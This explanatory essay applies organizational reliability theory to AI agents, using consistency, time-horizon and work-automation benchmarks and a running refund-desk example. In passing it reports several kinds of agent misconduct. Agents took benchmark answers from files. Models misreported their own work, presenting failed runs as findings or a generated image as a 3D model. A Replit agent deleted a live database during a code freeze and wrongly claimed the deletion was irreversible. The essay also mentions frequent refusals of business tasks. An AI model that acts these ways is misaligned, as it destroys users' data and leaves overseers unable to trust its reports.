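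Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that joint failures were more than twice as common as predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations.

The results vary a lot by task, however. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the same two families, although most of the other models resembled one another closely. Forecasting may exaggerate the similarity, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the forecasts off in the same direction. A company that wants to use a second model as a check would have to measure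 how often the two models fail together on the company's own cases.

Shared errors also weaken selection. Hannan and Freeman's argument depends on clients being able to leave an unreliable organization for a better one. If most shops rent similar models, a customer whose valid receipt is rejected at one shop may have it rejected at competing shops too. No shop then goes out of business because of the mistake, however many customers it harms.

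### Mature routines without trust, and copies that can change

Assumption 4 of the 1984 theory, that reproducibility rises with age, fits copied AI operations poorly. A copy of a three-year-old AI-run refund desk starts with mature routines but hasn't yet earned trust, so it may fail for the same reasons new organizations do, even while working as smoothly as an old one.

An AI-run operation could become less reproducible as it ages. If the agents keep notes, two copies that start on the same day will have different notes a month later and may treat the same request differently. The owner can keep the notes from diverging by freezing them, but then the agents won't remember later changes, such as a warehouse's new address. An older operation is also more likely to depend on a model that its supplier is about to retire.

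A more basic problem is that an AI desk can be reproducible without being inert, which contradicts Assumption 3, that high reproducibility generates strong pressure against change. The desk's owner can rewrite its instructions, test them on last month's requests before any customer is affected, and restore the old instructions if the results are worse. A company that has retrained 50 clerks can't restore their old habits so easily. Without Assumption 3, the step that leads to Theorem 1 fails for AI desks.

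Some resistance to change would probably remain even without clerks' habits, because other parts of the company come to depend on what the agent produces. If the accounts department's software expects a reason code with every refund, a small edit to the instructions can stop the monthly report, much like the cascades Hannan, Pólos and Carroll described. It is also hard to predict which decisions a reworded instruction will change. A cautious owner may leave a working file alone for years, as programmers often do with old code that nobody fully understands.

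## Tests that give AI agents the same task many times

A shop that never changes its agent's files keeps its routine the same, but its customers notice only whether the agent's work is equally consistent. Researchers can check this by giving an agent the same task several times under the same conditions and counting how often the result changes. This kind of test comes closest to measuring reliability in Hannan and Freeman's sense. Most tests of agents report only accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes successfully, often from a single attempt at each.

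### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each score 90% on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task, while the other is predictable and always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and fails on the rest. A single round of testing would not reveal this difference. If each agent tries every task five times, the erratic agent will succeed in all five runs on about 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵), compared with 90% for the predictable agent.

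Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University use a score called outcome consistency to measure this difference. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The erratic agent's score is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and the predictable agent's is 1.

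A firm can plan around the predictable agent if it can find out which tasks the agent fails. Suppose 20 of the refund desk's 200 daily requests come with foreign receipts, which the agent always misreads. The shop can send those 20 to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The erratic agent also gets 20 requests a day wrong, but they could be any of the 200, so the clerk would have to check them all.

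However, the erratic agent may be easier to improve. If its errors in separate runs are independent, the majority verdict of five runs will be right 99.1% of the time, whereas voting does nothing for the predictable agent. The shop would have to collect all five verdicts before paying anyone. Software would also have to compare the answers, which is simple for "pay" or "refuse" but much harder for a 30-page report.

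The difference between the two agents also matters to a customer who returns every month with the same kind of request. The predictable agent treats her the same way each time, so if it mishandles foreign receipts and she always has one, it will get her request wrong every month.

### What the Princeton team measured

Rabanser and colleagues reviewed how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries assess reliability, and drew four dimensions from their methods. Consistency is getting the same result under the same conditions, and robustness is coping when conditions change. Predictability is knowing when an agent is likely to fail, and safety is keeping failures from doing serious harm. They divided these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

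| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| Consistency | Trajectory | 1 minus the average difference between two runs, either in the mix of actions or in their order |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost or time across runs, divided by its mean |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
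| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, over groups of runs with similar confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
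| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of runs that broke a rule (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

Hannan and Freeman's definition corresponds most closely to outcome and resource consistency, because it covers both the quality and the timing of what an organization delivers. Trajectory consistency matters more for accountability. If an agent sometimes looks up the order before checking the policy and sometimes does the reverse, its actions are the same but their sequence varies, which makes its records harder for an auditor to compare.

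The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the rest of the time.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers' requests to change bookings or get refunds, and another AI model plays the customer. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

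Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the variation came from the rounding and server effects that Thinking Machines Lab had described. They then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword the instructions to resemble messages from real users, with typos and abbreviations; they renamed data fields and changed date formats; and they made some of the agent's tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

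### How often repeated runs disagree

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists outcome consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task disagree, with one succeeding and the other failing, is 0.625 × (1 − the score). Two runs therefore disagreed about 10% of the time for the most consistent agents and 26% of the time for the least consistent one.

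Four agents share the top consistency score of 0.84, and one of them has the lowest accuracy of any agent, 12.9%. It is consistent because it nearly always fails, so it would not meet Hannan and Freeman's minimum quality.

Structured work seems to make agents more consistent. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gives a total consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. An airline agent in τ-bench chooses among a limited number of tools, while an agent searching the web for GAIA can visit almost any page. The τ-bench figure is probably the better guide for an operation like the refund desk.

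Agents also vary from run to run in how much time and money they use. On GAIA, resource consistency scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, which means the standard deviation was typically between 26% and 62% of the average. A manager can still budget for a thousand runs, but a customer waiting for one answer will notice the variation. For most models, time and money use was less predictable on harder questions.

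Larger models were not generally more consistent than smaller ones. The figures below come from Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Google's Flash models are smaller and cheaper than its Pro models.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA outcome consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 59.0% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 71.8% | 0.66 |
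| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

The Flash models are at least as consistent as the Pro models in both generations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so it is more likely to use different ones on different runs.

The τ-bench differences are too small to support much by themselves, though. With only 26 tasks, the score falls by nearly 0.04 if an agent goes from always succeeding at one task to succeeding half the time. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on every run should score 0 over many runs, but it would average 0.2 with five runs per task.

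### Rewording, faults and confidence

Some agents handle "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" differently, even though the customer wants the same thing. On the GAIA benchmark, rewording the questions reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by a relative 31%, from 46.7% to about 32%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 12%, from 79.2% to about 70%. The newer model is more robust, but a company that tested it only on carefully written questions would still overestimate its accuracy in use.

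Agents seemed to cope much better with technical faults, and most scored close to 1. But the test was fairly gentle. In the researchers' published outline of the code, each call to a tool has a 20% chance of a fault, and the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore receives an error or a damaged response on only about 2% of calls. A task with 20 calls still has a 35% chance of at least one such fault, but a long outage, such as a shop's payment system being down all afternoon, would be harder to handle.

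Predictability matters because it determines whether a firm can leave some cases to the agent and send the rest to a person. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and the firm couldn't use its confidence to decide which cases to check.

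The discrimination score measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the most accurate models in the study, scored 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench. A refund desk that used this model's confidence to choose which requests a clerk should check would do little better than one that chose at random. On τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the only models whose confidence was even modestly useful for this purpose. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably over the two years.

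Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a refund desk needs to avoid. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance score of 0.936, so the model broke a rule in about 6% of runs. At 200 requests a day, that would be about 13 violations a day. The violations in the test had an average severity of 0.6, slightly worse than medium. GPT-4o, a much older model, decided what counted as a violation and how serious it was, so these figures depend on how reliable its judgments are.

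### Whether the gains are really small

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy produced only small improvements in reliability. OpenAI's models show this pattern in their consistency scores. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.80 for the December 2025 model. Four months later, GPT-5.5 reached an accuracy of 79.5%, but its outcome consistency rose only to 0.83.

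Whether these gains in reliability are small depends on the scale, however. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent failed five tasks out of six and still got 0.69, mostly because it scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency. When such a weak agent scores this high, no model can score much higher. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, overall reliability on τ-bench rose from 0.81 to 0.89, closing about 40% of the gap to a perfect score. Google's newer models also improved in outcome consistency by 0.10 or more on both benchmarks.

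The case that reliability has stagnated is stronger on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. So the evidence suggests that agents are becoming more reliable at structured work but have improved much less at open-ended work.

The team has also had to correct its own measurements. In an early version of the paper, a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the published range of 30% to 75% was actually the share of tasks on which they did. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on public websites, and blocked these routes. An agent that looks up the answer would seem both accurate and consistent.

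An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection to studying reliability separately is that it will follow from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. Under their formula, an agent with accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency can therefore add a lot of information about an agent that succeeds half the time, but hardly any about one that succeeds 99% of the time.

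The accuracy an unattended operation needs depends on the stakes. In *New Paper*, a post announcing the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that for high-stakes work, reliability stops being a separate problem when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. At the refund desk, 99% accuracy would mean two wrong decisions a day, 99.9% would mean one every five days, and 99.999% would mean one every 500 days. Few refund desks need 99.999% accuracy, but a hospital pharmacy might.

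According to the post, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years if the trend continued in a straight line. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though the data cannot yet confirm that judgment.

Another objection is that firms don't always want consistency. An agent that suggests names for a new product would be useless if it produced the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise firms to ignore metrics that don't suit their purpose. March's calculation supports this advice, since a firm that needs one outstanding result to beat many competitors can benefit from variance.

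All these results predate the current generation of models. The newest model tested is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks, covers newer ones. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives pass rates of 45.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 43.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure accuracy but don't show whether an agent would pass the same tasks again. The highest and lowest scores differ by four tasks, so another round of runs could easily change the models' order.

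### Longer tasks

An agent that reliably completes short tasks may be less reliable on long ones. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to 50%. Task length is the time a person needs, and the agent may be much faster. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

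In its original 2025 study, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, late that year, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The length of task at which the newer model succeeded half the time was about five times as long, but the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was less than twice as long. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model properly.

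In "Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?" (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing is 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the same exponential pattern as radioactive decay, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

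The model implies that high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, it gives these limits:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

METR's estimates provide a rough test of Ord's model, which predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. That would be 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not far from METR's estimate of 15, but 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times METR's estimate of 27. The gap for Opus 4.5 is too large to ignore, although the ratio between the two horizons partly reflects the shape of the smooth curve METR fits to its results to estimate them.

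One possible reason is that an agent is much better at some tasks than at others of the same length. Suppose its 50% horizon is 20 hours on half of all tasks and 20 minutes on the other half. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is just under 90 minutes, but its 80% horizon is only about 14 minutes, half of what Ord's formula would predict. It still completes 45% of three-hour tasks, compared with about 24% under the formula. The agent is partly like the predictable agent in the first example, because many of its failures fall on particular tasks. A firm that can identify those tasks can give the agent other tasks that are much longer than its 80% horizon suggests.

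Agents may also correct their mistakes, which the formula does not account for. Ord noticed that people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested that people may be better at fixing earlier errors. If agents are learning to do the same, they will come to fail long tasks less often than the table implies.

### Random and systematic errors

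Repeated runs also show whether an agent tends to make the same mistake or different ones. In "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated models' errors into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance), and defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

The two agents with 90% accuracy lie near opposite ends of this scale. With squared error, both have a total error of 0.1. The erratic agent's average result on each task is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of success, so its bias contributes 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The other 0.09 is variance, so the agent's incoherence is 90%. The predictable agent's results never vary, so its incoherence is zero.

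Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no better or even worse. This agrees with the Princeton finding that larger models are not always more consistent. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like a system determinedly pursuing a wrong goal.

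Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that is random, so it can rise even as the agent becomes more reliable. For example, one model might have a total error of 0.20, half of it random, and its successor a total error of 0.06, three-quarters of it random. The successor is more incoherent, but its random error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.045. Customers experience the amount of random error, so they would find the successor more consistent.

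Separating random from systematic error also helps in deciding how to fix an operation. Majority voting reduces only random error, so systematic error needs better instructions, a different model or a person who handles those cases. When the incoherence score is high, a refund desk that can run each request five times can therefore reduce much of its error by voting. An agent that moves a company's records to a new database can't do this, because it gets only one attempt.

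### Checking, recovery and cost

Benchmarks usually count a failure as final, but in a working company someone may catch the mistake before it does any damage. Suppose the erratic agent's 200 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, go through a check that catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly stops 5% of the correct ones. The clerk then reviews 27 cases a day, and only two errors reach customers. An agent with poor test scores could be part of a fairly reliable operation. But if the check is another copy of the same model, it may miss the errors it was supposed to catch.

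The Princeton team did not give people the same tasks five times. Human testers typically get more than 90% of GAIA's questions right, but that measures accuracy, not consistency. For selection, the relevant comparison is between an agent and the employees it might replace, and Kahneman and colleagues' noise audits showed that professionals can be far less consistent than their managers believe.

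Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm a failure does. GAIA requires an exact answer, so an agent that finds the right number but adds an unwanted word may fail the task, even though the same mistake by a worker would hardly matter. An agent that deletes a customer's records also fails one task. The harm score partly separates such cases, but its scale stops at 1, and in practice one severe loss can be thousands of times larger than another.

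Some features of the tests make agents look better than they would in daily use. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, points out that current evaluations measure individual tasks, while errors accumulate over the long sessions of real deployments. τ-bench starts every run with a fresh database. At a real refund desk, if an agent wrongly records at 9:00 that the warehouse has received a parcel, the false entry will still be there when the customer writes again at 4:00.

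## Tests of how AI performance varies from task to task

A shop can't choose which requests it gets, so an agent that handles each kind of request consistently may still give uneven service if it is much better at some kinds than at others. Researchers say such an agent has a jagged profile, meaning that it performs well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder to a person.

### How uneven ability reaches customers

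Suppose the refund desk's agent decides 95% of ordinary requests correctly but only 40% of gift returns. In most months, gift returns make up one request in ten, and the agent gets 89.5% of all requests right. After Christmas they rise to four in ten, and its accuracy falls to 73%. With 200 requests a day, its errors rise from 21 to 54, although nobody has changed its files. An agent that was right 89.5% of the time on both kinds of request would make about 21 errors a day in either season.

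When an agent is better at some tasks than others, the quality of its work will therefore change as the mix of tasks changes, which is variance over time in Hannan and Freeman's sense. Two shops with the same agent will also get different results if one of them sells more gifts.

As long as the mix of requests stays the same, however, unevenness does not make the desk less reliable. A customer picked at random has the same 89.5% chance of having their request handled correctly with either agent. The uneven agent's daily error count varies slightly less (a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with 4.3), because its results on ordinary requests are so predictable.

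Uneven performance does more harm when one job combines many tasks. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 50% of the time at the tenth, it averages 94% across the steps but completes the whole job only 46% of the time.

### The consultants' experiment

The term comes from "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it tested GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in using it.

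About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers described this kind of work as inside the frontier because GPT-4 was good at it. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands it should invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this case to be outside the frontier, since anyone relying on the numbers would choose the wrong brand unless they noticed certain details in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those with GPT-4 and training.

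These skilled professionals could have ignored the AI's advice, but many followed it. Graders also rated the AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a client would have had trouble telling good reports from bad ones.

Today's models would probably solve that case, but the word has survived. Ethan Mollick, one of the study's authors, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI," as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can.)

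### Unevenness in current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but few people could solve any of those mathematics problems, while millions use a computer at work every day.

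OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers without human help, and finds that the estimated rate varies by task. EconoTimes reports the main figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Tasks | Period | Completed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% (23% in March) |
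| Would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% (13% in March) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between the two kinds of work, while doubling the length of a task lowers success by only 11 points. At OpenAI, the kind of task apparently predicts success better than its length does, although the kinds of work may also differ in length. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the gains since March may not come only from better agents. Researchers presumably also avoid giving agents tasks they expect the agents to fail. If so, the agents' ability varies even more across all of the department's work than the table suggests.

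Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, tried to automate some of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

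In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on average. Epoch would still have rejected or requested changes to all of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgment. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

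Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

This is a strict test, because employees' first drafts often need changes too, and employees can ask a colleague what a good chart looks like. The October results also include only one attempt per task, so some of the failures may have been due to chance.

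### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients have already paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

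The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models may do better, but an agent at Fable 5's level would still fail to satisfy about five clients in six.

In the 2025 paper that introduced the index, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. A deliverable could have more than one of these faults. A client will notice an empty file immediately but may not notice a subtler fault until later.

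Models score much higher on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. It covers 44 occupations and mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. The index includes a lot of design, video and audio work, and its projects are longer, so both results can be right. But a manager who had seen only one of them would badly misjudge the model's abilities.

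GDPval also measured how serious the failures were. When GPT-5 lost to the professional, experts rated its work bad or worse in nearly 30% of cases and catastrophic in about 3%. Catastrophic work included insulting a customer and giving a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of all its work was catastrophic. That is a high rate for any business that produces thousands of documents a month, though GPT-5 is now an old model.

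A newer test, GDPx, covers only fields where its makers expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 19.3% on 206 tasks, although they consider the model bad at software engineering. They deliberately made the test very hard, so the low scores don't mean that models fail at four-fifths of professional work.

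Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are more self-contained than real jobs. An agent could score well on both and still fail at work that requires it to find out what the client wants.

### Whether the system signals its limits

An uneven agent would be easy to manage if it stopped whenever a task was beyond it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate.

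The table gives the rates that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026. The last two columns apply those rates to the refund desk, assuming that 20 requests a day are more than the agent can handle and that it guesses on them as often as it did on the test.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong decisions a day | Requests passed to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 12 | 8 |
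| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 2 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | 1 | 19 |

A model with a low rate can still give more wrong answers than one with a high rate, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and answers 59% of the rest incorrectly will make about three errors. One that gets 40 right and answers 11% of the rest incorrectly will make about seven, but it will also decline the other 53 questions, which a shop could pass to a clerk.

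The test covers facts, but an agent can fail at a long task without reaching a question it knows it can't answer. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator, although its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety found that agents generally overrate their own work, and that having a second agent criticize it improved the results.

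The Princeton tests of agents' confidence support the same conclusion, since most models' confidence on airline tasks did little to distinguish their successes from their failures. A firm will usually have to find out for itself where its agent is weak.

### Routing work around weak spots

Managers can reply that they have always given each task to someone who can do it, and that the refund desk could send gift returns to a clerk. Epoch already divides its work this way. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it.

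Routing is easiest when something marks the difficult case. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports a test of 657 business tasks in which Fable 5.1's safety system refused steps in about 40% of the tasks. The software passed those steps to another model, Claude Opus 5, and then let Fable finish. It could do this because a refusal is visible, whereas an agent that misreads a gift receipt and pays the wrong person gives no sign of the error. Together, the two models completed only 31.4% of the tasks.

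People's abilities are also uneven, and a good surgeon may be bad at preparing taxes. But employers can judge roughly what a person can do from job titles, licenses and references. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others. An employer can therefore reasonably assume that an accountant who can handle a merger can also read a receipt.

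That assumption is much less safe for AI, which often fails at different tasks from the ones people find hard. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models can finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes that take people hours, but can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

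"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides," a large MIT study in which workers judged whether AI could do written tasks from their own occupations, also found that length mattered little. Success fell by only six or seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer, according to MIT Sloan. Fortune (2026) reports that AI did better on the written tasks of construction and maintenance jobs than on those of legal and IT jobs, so in this comparison AI did worse on roughly the work that people consider more skilled. The study also gives some reason to think that AI performance is less jagged than the worst examples suggest, since models did minimally sufficient work on roughly 50% to 75% of tasks, though a freelancer's client would apply a much higher standard.

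Weak spots also differ from model to model. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. Even an update within one model family can change the weak spots. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra had weaker safety filters than GPT-6 Astra, but that the newer model itself refused tasks that the older one's filters had blocked. A company that had listed which requests to send elsewhere would have to recheck the list when the model changed.

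Measuring an agent's reliability on each kind of task takes many trials. If an agent handles 30 requests of one kind without an error, its true failure rate on that kind could still plausibly be almost 10%. A firm with 200 kinds of task would need 6,000 trials for even this rough an estimate, and would need to repeat them for every new model. New models sometimes arrive within months, as when Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026.

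Having AI grade the trials would make them much cheaper, but AI grading is least reliable for new models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on four older agents. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, while people rated only 6.3% as successful. It overestimated Opus 4.8 by a similar margin. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two models, but not decide whether either was good enough to work unattended.

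Variation in AI performance from task to task matters more to firms whose work is more varied. A refund desk may handle only a dozen kinds of request, so its owner could test a new model on 30 old examples of each before using it with customers. A consulting firm has no such stock of examples, because its next project may be unlike any it has done before.

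## Incident reports and the frequency of severe errors

A shop that tests its agent on 30 old examples of each kind of request may well discover that the agent misreads gift receipts, but it will almost certainly miss a mistake that happens once in 10,000 requests. That mistake can matter more than all the common ones together if it is a severe error, meaning a rare failure whose damage far exceeds the value of the task. Benchmarks are also too small to catch such errors. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its airline runs, but 26 tasks are too few to show how often an agent would destroy an airline's booking records.

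Most public evidence about severe errors comes from reports of single incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents broadly as events that did or could have caused harm. A reader can learn from a good report how a failure happened and how much damage it did. But reports rarely include the number of similar runs in which nothing went wrong, so the reader can't tell whether to expect the failure once in 1,000 runs or once in a billion.

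### Two deleted databases and a breached portal

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a way to undo database changes.

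When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A language model can write such a sentence whether or not anything like panic preceded the deletion, so this explanation is weak evidence about the cause. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, a change that did not depend on knowing the cause.

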